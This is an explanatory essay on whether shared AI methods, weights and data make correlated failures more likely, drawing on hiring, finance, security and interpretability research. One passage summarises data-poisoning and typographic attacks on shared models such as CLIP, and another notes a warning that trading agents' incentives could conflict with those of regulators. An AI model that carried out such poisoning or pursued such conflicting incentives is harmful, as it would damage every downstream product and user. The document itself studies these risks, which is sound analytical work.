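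Each tenfold increase in a model's number of parameters lowers the loss by 16%, and each doubling lowers it by 5%. Halving the loss would require a model about 9,000 times as large. In a blog post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind consider this a modest improvement for a lot of hardware. They attribute the 5% to doubling the computation, but in the original paper it comes from doubling the number of parameters, and doubling the computation lowers the loss by closer to 3%.

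The return on scaling is modest but reliable, and its reliability attracts investment. Before paying for a very expensive training run, a company can use a formula to estimate the loss the model will reach, though the formula doesn't predict when the model will learn a particular skill. The cost also limits how many companies can take part, so scaling may leave the world with a single method and fewer separately trained models.

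Another advantage is that engineers can reuse a trained network where labels are scarce. This already helped in the 2014 ImageNet contest, where the detection task had fewer than half a million training pictures. One track allowed outside data, and most teams in it added the much larger set of pictures from the classification task. The University of Amsterdam's team entered both tracks and scored 32.0 out of 100 without outside data and 35.4 with it. Today, a developer with a few thousand labelled examples would normally start from somebody else's pretrained model. Reuse makes the risk question more serious than the other advantages do, because different products then share the same weights as well as the same method.

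### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from 70 years of AI research that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. In his view, a simpler method eventually overtakes these programs by using far more computation, which has become cheap in the meantime.

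In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Much the same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep networks later replaced the statistical models. Computer vision researchers likewise discarded SIFT, a hand-designed method for detecting and describing image features.

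Sutton chose his examples in hindsight and didn't look for cases in which more computation failed to help, but his argument passed one test after he published it. Convolution builds in the assumption that an edge or a texture looks the same anywhere in a picture. The vision transformer mostly does without this assumption. As Sutton would have expected, it did worse than convolutional networks when trained on a small dataset and better when trained on a large one.

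However, the lesson favours any method that can use more computation. Sutton names two, search and learning, and the 1997 chess program did hardly any learning. So the lesson can explain why hand-written rules lost, but not why deep networks and transformers replaced them.

Sutton also gives no timescale for his argument. Wayve and Tesla use it to support a single large network, but Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and Waymo has to carry passengers now. If he is right, a safeguard that depends on hand-written knowledge will fall further behind the main system every year. The gap matters less if the safeguard has a narrow job, such as checking that a path doesn't cross a kerb.

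### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) attributes the success of deep neural networks to a *hardware lottery*, her term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main ideas behind AlexNet were decades old. Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. Training took three days, and ordinary processors (CPUs) were too slow for much larger networks. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed mainly for video games, can do thousands of multiplications at once, and multiplication makes up most of a neural network's computation. Hooker describes a task that took 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 but only two CPU cores and four GPUs a year later.

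Chips have also influenced the design of the networks. Wu and colleagues let only the first layer of their encoder read each sentence in both directions, because if every layer had done so, they could have kept only two GPUs busy at a time. Vaswani and colleagues computed attention with dot products instead of another method that was similar in theory, because dot products can use highly optimised code for multiplying tables of numbers. The other method gave better results with long queries and keys, so they divided the dot products by √d to compensate.

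The transformer's biggest advantage on a GPU is that it can process all the words of a training sentence at once, while a recurrent network has to finish one word before starting the next. For a sentence of n tokens with embeddings of length d, Vaswani and colleagues put the work in each layer at roughly n² × d for attention and n × d² for a recurrent network. With d at 512:

- 50 tokens: about 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for the recurrent network
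- 5,000 tokens: about 12.8 billion for attention and 1.3 billion for the recurrent network

Developers use the transformer for long texts even though it does more arithmetic on them than the methods it replaced. One reason is that GPUs can do the extra arithmetic in parallel. Another is that attention connects every word directly to every other, which makes links between distant words easier to learn.

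The comparison of training computation also depends on the hardware. Vaswani and colleagues estimated computation by multiplying the training time, the number of GPUs and the speed of each GPU. This method overstates the arithmetic done by a system that leaves much of a GPU idle. The transformer does save GPU time, but part of that saving may come from how well it fits the chip.

None of this proves that a better method lost, as *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out. It describes a feedback loop in which a model that trains efficiently attracts more investment and better tools until its dominance looks inevitable. Testing whether an alternative would have done as well would require giving it comparable chips, software and years of refinement. Hooker's example of a possibly better method that lost is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that ran poorly on existing hardware.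 *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests text diffusion, which generates text by removing noise, as image generators do. This example is less convincing because text diffusion models usually contain a transformer and run on the same chips.

The SIGARCH post warns of an "innovation monoculture", in which a single limitation of the favoured approach could stall progress. Well-developed alternatives would make it easier to deal with both this danger and the separate one of many systems failing at once. There is strong evidence that networks beat hand-designed features, but weaker evidence that the transformer is much better than other networks would be if researchers had developed them as far. Replacing the transformer might therefore sacrifice less performance than today's comparisons suggest, but another deep network would still share the basic method.

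### Where other methods hold on

Driving is a partial exception, because a company has to show that its car is safe as well as make it safe. Understanding AI points out that safety is hard to show with one large network whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Waymo can test its components separately, and its validation layer checks each planned path.

Vision-language models can also misjudge an object's position, miss it or report one that isn't there, and lidar helps compensate for these errors. Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* mentions external microphones as well as lidar, radar and cameras. These sensors measure the car's surroundings in several independent ways, but neural networks still interpret the readings, so the data is more varied than the method used to interpret it.

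The clearest exception has been tabular data, such as a bank's spreadsheet of loan applicants with columns for income, age and debts. Gradient-boosted trees were usually the strongest method there. They consist of a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found in 2022 that tree-based models still beat deep networks on tables of around 10,000 rows.

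This has since become less clear. In January 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their model TabPFN did better than carefully tuned trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. On TabArena, a benchmark from later that year, boosted trees were still among the strongest methods, but deep networks had caught up when given enough computing time. TabPFN is a transformer, and its developers pretrained it on artificially generated tables. If a bank switched to it from trees trained on its own records, it would be using the same method as chatbots and the same weights as every other bank that made the switch.

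## The view that a shared basis makes large failures more likely

If every bank judged its loan applicants with TabPFN, a flaw in that one model could make all of them reject the same borrower. Bommasani and colleagues raised this worry about AI in general in their 2021 report, which calls the field's growing uniformity *homogenization*. They compare a foundation model to a part that many manufacturers put in their cars or aircraft, because one factory fault in such a part can cause serious failures in several industries.

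A foundation model's abilities come from training, so there is no design to check it against, as an inspector would check a car part against a drawing. Bommasani and colleagues stress how little researchers know about when these models fail, and they call "aggressive homogenization" under these conditions "risky business". A company that adapts a foundation model can't get a list of the defects it is taking on.

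Their report also describes how an attacker might affect every product adapted from a shared model by planting malicious examples in the model's training data. They cite Carlini and Terzis, who found that a targeted attack on models like CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with text, could require changing only two of 3 million training examples. Even without tampering with its training data, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when somebody stuck a label with the word "iPod" on it. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a self-driving system that reads the word "green" on a billboard and mistakes it for a green light.

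Most of these dangers require shared weights, but some require only shared data. Many models trained on ImageNet learned to use green grass as a clue that a picture contains a cow, so they are all likely to do poorly on pictures of a cow on a beach. Bommasani and colleagues left open how often shared data leads to shared failures, and called for more research.

### The arithmetic of correlated failure

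Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run an AI system with a 0.001 probability of failing on any given day. The table compares two extreme cases. In one, the failures are independent. In the other, the only cause of failure is a defect that all the systems share, and its trigger reaches all of them on the same day.

| | Independent systems | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 1 | 1 |
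| Days without any failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Ten or more failures on one day | About 1 day in 10 million | 1 day in 1,000 |
| All 1,000 fail on one day | Practically never | 1 day in 1,000 |

Ten million days is about 27,000 years, and 1,000 days is less than three years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so sharing makes things worse only if the harm grows faster than the number of failures. In hospitals it probably would. If one system fails, a neighbouring hospital can take the urgent patients while technicians repair it, but if all the systems fail, no neighbouring hospital can take them. If each failure put a spelling mistake in a letter, a thousand mistakes on one day would do no more harm than one a day for a thousand days.

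The shared defect is also harder to discover from past performance. The hospitals with independent systems would have about 365 failures a year to learn from. With the shared defect, there is a 69% chance that a year passes without any failures, and a regulator looking at that year's records would find no sign of the defect.

Real systems usually lie somewhere between these extremes. The correlation between two systems' failures, written ρ (rho), is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. For N systems that each fail with probability p, and with the same ρ for every pair, the variance of the number of failures is:

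variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Np(1 − p) is the variance for independent systems. The term (N − 1)ρ appears because each system can fail along with any of the N − 1 others. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the number of failures typically strays from its average. For the 1,000 hospitals:

- ρ = 0: √0.999, or about 1 failure
- ρ = 0.1: √(0.999 × 100.9), or about 10 failures
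- ρ = 1: √(0.999 × 1,000), or about 32 failures

Even a correlation (ρ) of 0.01 between failures, which would be hard to notice between two hospitals, more than triples the standard deviation of the number of failures across the whole group, compared with independent failures. If ρ is 0.1, one system's failure raises the probability that any given other system fails the same day from 0.1% to about 10%.

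The formula gives the size of the spread but not its shape. A ρ of about 0.1 could mean that roughly 100 systems fail together every 100 days, or that failures are scattered for 27 years and then all 1,000 systems fail at once. These patterns call for quite different preparations, so a measured correlation isn't enough for planning.

The arithmetic is the same whatever the systems share. People disagree about how large ρ is at each level of sharing. Even for copies of the same model, ρ can be well below 1, because the copies receive different inputs. For two separately trained networks, only measurement can show how far ρ is from 0.

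### The comparison with computer viruses

Computer security specialists compared software to farming long before foundation models existed. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned about the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate ran on more than 97% of computers. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, could spread quickly because nearly every computer it reached had the same vulnerabilities. Geer and colleagues called this *cascade failure* and gave the Slammer and Nimda worms as examples.

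Redundancy, meaning a backup of the same type, protects against random faults. If two machines each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But the backup doesn't help against an attack that works on both machines. Protecting against such an attack requires diversity, meaning a machine of a different type.

Geer and colleagues were too optimistic when they said that governments could "moot monoculture risk" by requiring that no operating system run on more than half the computers in a critical industry. Suppose the 1,000 hospitals switch to two different systems, with 500 hospitals using each, and each system has its own independent defect with a daily probability of 0.001. All the hospitals now fail together only one day in a million, but 500 of them fail together about one day in 500, which is twice as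 often as all 1,000 failed under a single system. The standard deviation of the number of hospitals failing each day falls from 32 to 22.

The report's publisher, the CCIA, is a trade association that had already warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. It said the report's seven specialists reached their conclusions independently. Their argument about worms doesn't depend on who published it, although their proposals for regulating Microsoft deserve more caution.

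The comparison works best for AI products with the same weights. An attacker who finds an input that fools one copy can try it on all the others, much as a worm's creator can rely on every Windows computer having the same flaw. The comparison works less well for products that share only a method. Geer and colleagues regarded a second operating system as real diversity, even though operating systems have a lot in common. By that standard, two networks that different companies trained on different data might also count as diverse, unless they have the same weaknesses.

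Slammer is also a reason not to rely too much on repairing a shared model once for everybody. Microsoft had released a patch six months before the worm struck, but many users hadn't installed it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace the model for all its users at once. But when other companies have downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them, each has to repair its own copy.

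### When a better algorithm leads to worse decisions

A shared model can do harm without any attack or unusual event. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple mathematical model of hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking and is more accurate than either firm's own. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Total welfare is the combined value of the two people hired.

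If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the next candidate from the same ranking. If the algorithm has badly underrated an excellent candidate, both firms miss that person. When each firm makes its own ranking, the second may notice someone the first overlooked.

This example uses the Mallows model, one of the standard models of ranking errors in their paper. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a firm's own ranking half as likely. The algorithm is slightly more accurate, so each such pair divides the probability of its ranking by 2.2. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 60% of the time.

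| Rankings in use | Average value of the person hired |
|---|---|
| Both firms use their own | 1.241 for each firm |
| Only one firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 for that firm, 1.227 for the other |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 1.239 for each firm |

A firm makes a better hire on average if it uses the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than when they ranked the candidates themselves. The best candidate also goes without a job 12.4% of the time, up from 11.6%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare their result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

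They proved that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

- If two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than its second choice. This makes an independent ranking useful to the firm that hires second.
- The firm that hires second does better on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is then more likely to remain.

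Under these conditions, however accurate the firms are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both will choose even though sharing it lowers total welfare. If the algorithm is accurate enough, though, both firms gain, because its accuracy outweighs the loss of a second opinion.

The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other models don't. In the Plackett-Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which the firm that hires second does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

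The losses in their examples are modest. In one with three candidates, welfare is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. The average candidate there is worth zero, so this is 4% of what the firms gain over hiring at random. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. They can also construct cases in which total welfare is negative, meaning that the people hired cost more than they produce. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture.

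The hiring model is therefore weak support for the view that sharing leads to *large* failures. It predicts a small, continuing loss, which Kleinberg and Raghavan think could easily go unnoticed because no sudden event draws attention to it. The proof requires both firms to have exactly the same ranking, which for AI means shared weights or a shared supplier. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that very similar rankings would have much the same effect. If so, separately trained models could also cause the loss, but only if their errors were similar enough.

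### The same person rejected everywhere

An interviewer who rejects applicants for a silly reason does limited harm, because the next interviewer probably doesn't share the prejudice. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) accept that a single arbitrary decision need not wrong anyone, but they are concerned about a system that makes the same arbitrary decision throughout a sector. They point out that one algorithm can replace thousands of people who each had their own criteria, some good, some bad and some arbitrary.

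Suppose five employers each wrongly screen out 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject one qualified applicant in 3,125, but if they use the same algorithm, all five reject one in five. The average error rate is the same in both cases, and the algorithm might have equal error rates for men and women or for different ethnic groups, so the usual tests of fairness might not reveal the problem.

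The writer Cathy O'Neil describes the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for one job after another and was rejected each time. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition. Hedden and Raghavan retell the story but dispute the wider argument, on the grounds that the number of jobs stays the same and somebody else gets the job.

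Creel and Hellman extend their argument to different algorithms based on the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain how different models could all reject the same person. Suppose a group of qualified people makes up one in 1,000 of the population, and five firms train their models on the same 1,000 randomly chosen records. The probability that the records include nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case, the records contain no evidence that people in the group are qualified, and all five models may reject them.

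If each firm had collected its own 1,000 records, the probability that all five sets lacked the group would be 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%. The probability would be the same if the firms pooled their records into one set of 5,000. One large shared dataset protects against this particular danger as well as five small separate ones, so the danger comes from too little data rather than from sharing as such.

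Some errors come from random choices made during training, such as the starting weights, so a second run on the same data may produce a model that gets right a difficult case the first got wrong. Cohen and colleagues proved that for certain learning algorithms, the probability that every run makes the same mistake falls exponentially with the number of runs. Separate training can therefore protect against some errors even if the data is the same, but not against those caused by examples missing from the data. The proofs concern simple yes-or-no decisions, so researchers have to measure how much of this protection large networks provide in practice.

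### Deep learning in finance

In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey come closest to arguing that the method itself is a danger. They argue that if most of the financial sector adopted deep learning, the sector could become more uniform and interconnected, and therefore more fragile. Gensler was then a professor at MIT and later chaired the SEC, which regulates US financial markets.

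Failures are especially likely to spread in finance because firms affect one another through prices. If many trading models sell the same shares, the price drops, which may lead other models to sell as well. This can cause a crash even when selling is sensible for each firm alone. By contrast, two chatbots that give the same bad advice to two strangers usually don't make each other's advice worse.

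Vereckey writes in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance* that Gensler and Bailey describe five ways in which deep learning could make a crisis more likely. These involve different levels of sharing. Gensler and Bailey expect models built on the same datasets to make "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep". If many brokers used the same chatbot to give investment advice, their customers might all buy or sell together, a risk that comes from shared weights or infrastructure. Trading models at different firms might also begin to coordinate, even without sharing a dataset or a supplier. Gaps in regulation are a further danger, because lightly regulated start-ups may adopt the technology faster than large banks.

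Of their arguments, only the one about model design is mainly about deep learning itself. They worry that deep learning models are unusually sensitive and could make rare, extreme events more common. Institutional Investor's *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries* quotes them warning of "monocultures of model design". This is plausible, but the same kind of network can learn very different trading strategies from different data and goals, so a shared design doesn't by itself explain why two firms would sell at the same time.

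Gensler and Bailey present their main claim as a hypothesis in one passage, but in another, quoted in Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023), they "conclude that deep learning is likely to increase systemic risks". "Hypothesis" is more accurate because they were writing about a stage of adoption finance had not yet reached. As SEC chair, Gensler put more emphasis on shared models. Vereckey reports that Gensler told *The New York Times* about the danger of the whole country relying on a handful of foundation models.

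In his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed trading agents based on deep learning. According to a summary by the website FIN, he saw a risk that these agents could make markets brittle and highly correlated. He also warned that their incentives could conflict with those of regulators and the public.

Opacity is the part of this argument that applies most clearly to deep learning as a method. Axios quotes Gensler as writing that if the predictions of deep learning "were explainable, they wouldn't be used in the first place". Regulators who can't tell why a model makes its predictions may not notice that several firms' models depend on the same misleading pattern until those models all fail. Opacity makes such joint failures harder to predict, though it doesn't cause them. The same difficulty exists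 for chatbots, image generators and driving systems, even if they share neither data nor weights.

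## The view that the shared basis is harmless or an advantage

Manish Raghavan helped develop the hiring model in which two firms do worse by sharing an algorithm, but he has since co-written a detailed defence of monoculture. In their April 2026 paper, Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture is "less problematic than its critics have supposed". They mostly study an extreme form, in which every firm hires entirely by one shared ranking, because they reason that if even this is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

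People who hold this view don't accept the comparison between shared neural networks and single-crop farming as evidence by itself. A pest that kills a crop destroys food, but an algorithm that wrongly rejects an applicant leaves the job open for somebody else. Critics can reply that the comparison suits computer worms much better, because no other machine gains when a worm disables one.

### A fixed number of jobs

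Creel and Hellman worry about the applicant whom every employer rejects. Hedden and Raghavan answer that rejection by one firm needn't mean rejection by all, even if the firms share an algorithm. The first firm hires the top-ranked candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90.

In the smallest example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. Firm 1 chooses first, and every ranking of the candidates is equally likely.

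- One shared ranking: there are six possible rankings, and C misses out in the two that put C last. The probability is 2/6, or one third.
- Two separate rankings: there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs. Firm 1 puts A first in two of its six rankings, and firm 2 prefers B to C in three of its six, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. In another six, firm 1 hires B and firm 2 prefers A to C. The probability is 12/36, which is also one third.

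The two answers must be the same, because one of the three always misses out and nothing in the example distinguishes C from the others. The same goes for groups. If ten people in 100 miss out, the probability that they are exactly the members of one particular group of ten is about 1 in 17 trillion under either system.

Real algorithms don't rank people at random, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that the answer depends on how the algorithms do rank them. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, a shared one is certain to shut a group out, while a mixture might not. But a mixture can also shut out people no algorithm ranks last. If firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, then B is second on both lists and gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the following year, B misses out again. If the firms shared a ranking, reversing it would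 give a job to the person who had been last.

The critics now have evidence from real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that one supplier, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. Applicants played short computer games, and a trained model recommended them or not based on how they played. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if their decisions had been independent, very roughly 3% of these people (0.418⁴) would have been rejected from all four. The study also used a more careful baseline, with a separate rejection rate for each position. Whatever number of positions people applied for, rejection from all of them was more common than this baseline predicted.

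They also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But in a simulation of people applying more widely within related jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Part of this pattern may reflect real differences between applicants, since a person who does badly in one assessment may do badly in an unrelated one too. Bommasani and colleagues point out that rejections looked independent in an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. However, its designers had made the applications equally appealing, so there was little difference in quality to produce a pattern. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) similarly report that the excess agreement between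 language models shrinks when the analysis allows for some questions being harder than others.

The argument from a fixed number of jobs doesn't fully answer the pymetrics findings. Pymetrics recommends everyone who scores above a threshold, so with more varied models, more applicants could reach a human recruiter even if the number of jobs stayed the same. Hedden and Raghavan think this matters little unless it changes who is eventually hired. They compare a rejected applicant to a sports team that misses the playoffs but had a chance when the season began. The pymetrics study covers recommendations, not final hires, so it can't show how many people went without a job as a result.

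### Finding discrimination

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect when all firms use the same algorithm, because an auditor can trace the results to a single ranking. With many algorithms, hiring outcomes also depend on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first.

The pymetrics data shows how such an audit can miss discrimination. US regulators check whether a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed it for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

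Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains the discrepancy in an interview in Smith's *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026). A model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and reject it for finance jobs, yet look balanced on average. She says the supplier's published audits, which showed no measurable bias, were aggregated in this way.

The case still gives Hedden and Raghavan some support. One supplier's records let the researchers compare 1,746 positions, and because the models always give the same answer to the same input, the researchers could also run them for jobs the applicants had never applied for. Nobody could do that with 156 separate hiring departments. But Bana knows of no other independent team with this kind of access, and an algorithm being easier to audit helps only if its owner lets outsiders examine it.

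### What separate algorithms do better

Hedden and Raghavan concede that diverse algorithms can pool more information. In their simulations, each candidate has a true value, and each firm estimates it with a typical error of 0.5. The average of 25 independent estimates has a typical error of 0.5/√25 = 0.1, but if all 25 firms share one estimate, the typical error remains 0.5.

The advantage shrinks if the firms' errors are similar, as they probably would be if their algorithms learned from overlapping data. When any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of n estimates is:

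0.5 × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With 25 firms and a ρ of 0.5, this gives 0.36 instead of 0.1. Hedden and Raghavan use this to argue that diversity is less valuable than its supporters think. Their argument is an awkward defence of a shared basis, though, because it assumes that separately built algorithms already make many of the same mistakes.

Separate algorithms also explore more, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most convincing objection to monoculture. Suppose the better of two restaurants has a bad first week. If everyone follows the same ratings, customers stop going and nobody discovers the mistake. With five separate sets of ratings, the restaurant will probably have started well on some of them. In a simulation of this kind of choice, 1,000 people choosing in turn identified the better option more often when they learned in separate groups. In a hiring simulation with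 100 candidates and 200 rounds, separate algorithms also did better than a single algorithm of the same quality.

As a remedy, Hedden and Raghavan propose an *ensemble*, one shared algorithm that combines the information from many. In their simulations of information pooling, an ensemble led to the best hires, separate algorithms did slightly worse, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse still. The ensemble also led to better hires than separate algorithms in the exploration test. But somebody would first have to collect all the data and build all the component models. They admit that this may be impractical, and that asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

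An ensemble can't supply information that none of its components has. A shared dataset may miss a small group altogether, and Cohen and colleagues show how much extra data it can take to protect that group. In the earlier example of 1,000 records, the chance of missing the group was 37%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6.9 times as much. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) instead argues for maintaining meaningful variety among the algorithms that control people's opportunities.

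Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. They rely on a theorem in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, which states that if firms freely choose their sources of advice, the total value of the people they hire is at least half the best achievable total.

The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best possible ones. If at least half of the best possible total comes from people who, under the actual choices, have already been hired when their firm's turn comes, then the actual total includes those people and is at least half of the best. Otherwise, more than half comes from people who are still available, and their firms could do at least as well as in the best arrangement by switching to the choices they make there. Since no firm can gain by switching, these firms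 must already be doing that well, so the actual total is again at least half of the best.

The guarantee allows half the value to be lost, which is not very reassuring, although Hedden and Raghavan say the loss is usually much smaller. The theorem also requires that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. An algorithm that systematically underrates a group breaks this condition, and if the violation is bad enough, the loss has no limit.

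### Failures without a fixed total

The argument about fixed places applies to university admissions and, roughly, to lending, but not to crashes or outages. If a driverless car fails to detect a pedestrian, no other car becomes more likely to detect one, and when a chatbot goes down in one hospital, other hospitals gain nothing. Hedden and Raghavan don't claim otherwise, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

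Competition may encourage variety even when nothing prevents everyone from making the same choice. Film awards could all go to the same actor, but audiences would soon stop watching the later ceremonies. People who use generative AI also want their work to stand out, which is plausibly a reason to expect some variety in generated images. There is much less reason to expect it in perception systems, because a carmaker gains no advantage if its cars read a stop sign differently from its competitors' cars.

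### Attacks that diversity makes easier

In computer security, the case for uniformity doesn't depend on a fixed total. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to put almost identical software on its desktop computers. He and his co-author Ken Birman distinguish three kinds of attack:

- *Configuration attacks* exploit mistakes in how somebody set up a machine. Experts can check one standard set-up much more carefully than thousands of different ones, so uniformity helps.
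- *Technology attacks* exploit errors in the software itself. Uniformity makes these more damaging, because the same attack works on every machine.
- *Trust attacks* exploit the access that machines on a network give one another. Diversity makes these easier, because an attacker can break into whichever machine is weakest and use it to reach the rest.

Suppose a computer network uses five different systems, each with an independent 10% chance of having a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, while the chance that all five do is 0.001%. With one system throughout, both chances are 10%. Diversity is therefore better for the defender if the attacker needs to break into every machine, and worse if one is enough.

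Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommend combining a monoculture with automated diversity. Windows Vista already did this to some extent by randomising where programs and data sat in memory. An attack that relied on something being at a particular address would usually fail. But the program would often crash instead, so the defence replaces a break-in with an outage, which could still endanger the passengers of a driverless car.

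Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 warning about Microsoft, later became more sceptical of software diversity. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) argues that one operating system secured by experts is much safer than two run by less skilled staff. He also points out that potatoes have hundreds of varieties, while a company might manage two operating systems, and "two is little better than one".

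People who worry about monoculture can accept all this and still object that attackers adapt. The Air Force report itself warns that once a standard set-up has removed the easy mistakes, attackers will turn to software flaws, where a monoculture is weakest. The workshop also had no data on how common each kind of attack was.

The same distinction is useful for AI. A company that gives a chatbot access to files it doesn't need has made a configuration mistake, and a well-tested standard set-up could prevent it. An altered image that makes a network misread a sign is closer to a technology attack. Using several different networks would help against it only if the image didn't fool them all.

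### Shared repair and scrutiny

When many users run the same software, they can also find its faults for one another. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose that copies of a program monitor themselves for flaws and attacks, and warn the other copies when they find one.

The benefit can be large. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI system 100 times a day, and each system has a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. If every company has a different system with a different fault, each fault takes about 100 days on average to appear, and the companies have at least 1,000 failures before they have repaired every system. If they all use the same system, the fault appears within a few hours on average. If a repair then reaches everyone a day later, there are about 11 failures in total.

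This calculation assumes that failures occur at scattered times and that somebody notices them. If a blizzard triggers the fault everywhere on the same morning, the warning comes too late. Repairs can also fail. A driverless-taxi company can update its whole fleet at once, but a faulty update would reach every car just as quickly. Repairing a network usually means training it further, which can change its behaviour in situations it handled correctly before.

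Uniformity also lets researchers study a few widely used models in depth, and techniques for inspecting one kind of model can work on another because the models share a method. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined InceptionV1, a version of the network that won the 2014 ImageNet contest. They traced how units that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels combine into a unit that detects cars, and they called such a group of connected units a *circuit*.

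Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to small language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They found attention operations that locate an earlier appearance of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. The details were new because image-recognition networks like InceptionV1 have no attention, but the strategy of tracing a behaviour through the weights still worked.

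Many units in both image and language models respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate a language model's mixed signals into features with clearer meanings. In 2024 they reported a feature in one of their Claude models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although they had trained the autoencoder on text alone.

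In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced some chains of features from question to answer. When they asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a feature for Texas active between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with features for another state, the model gave that state's capital instead. However, their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The same year, a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful requests, and made them a lower priority in its research.

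When networks share a method, tools transfer between them more easily than findings do. Engineers could use sparse autoencoders on a driving network, but they couldn't work out what it had learned by studying a chatbot's features unless the two networks shared weights. Outsiders also need access to a network's weights to use these tools, and many companies keep the weights private. Attackers have as much reason as researchers to concentrate on a widely used model, and they can keep what they find to themselves.

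## The view that the risk lies in shared models and suppliers, not in the method

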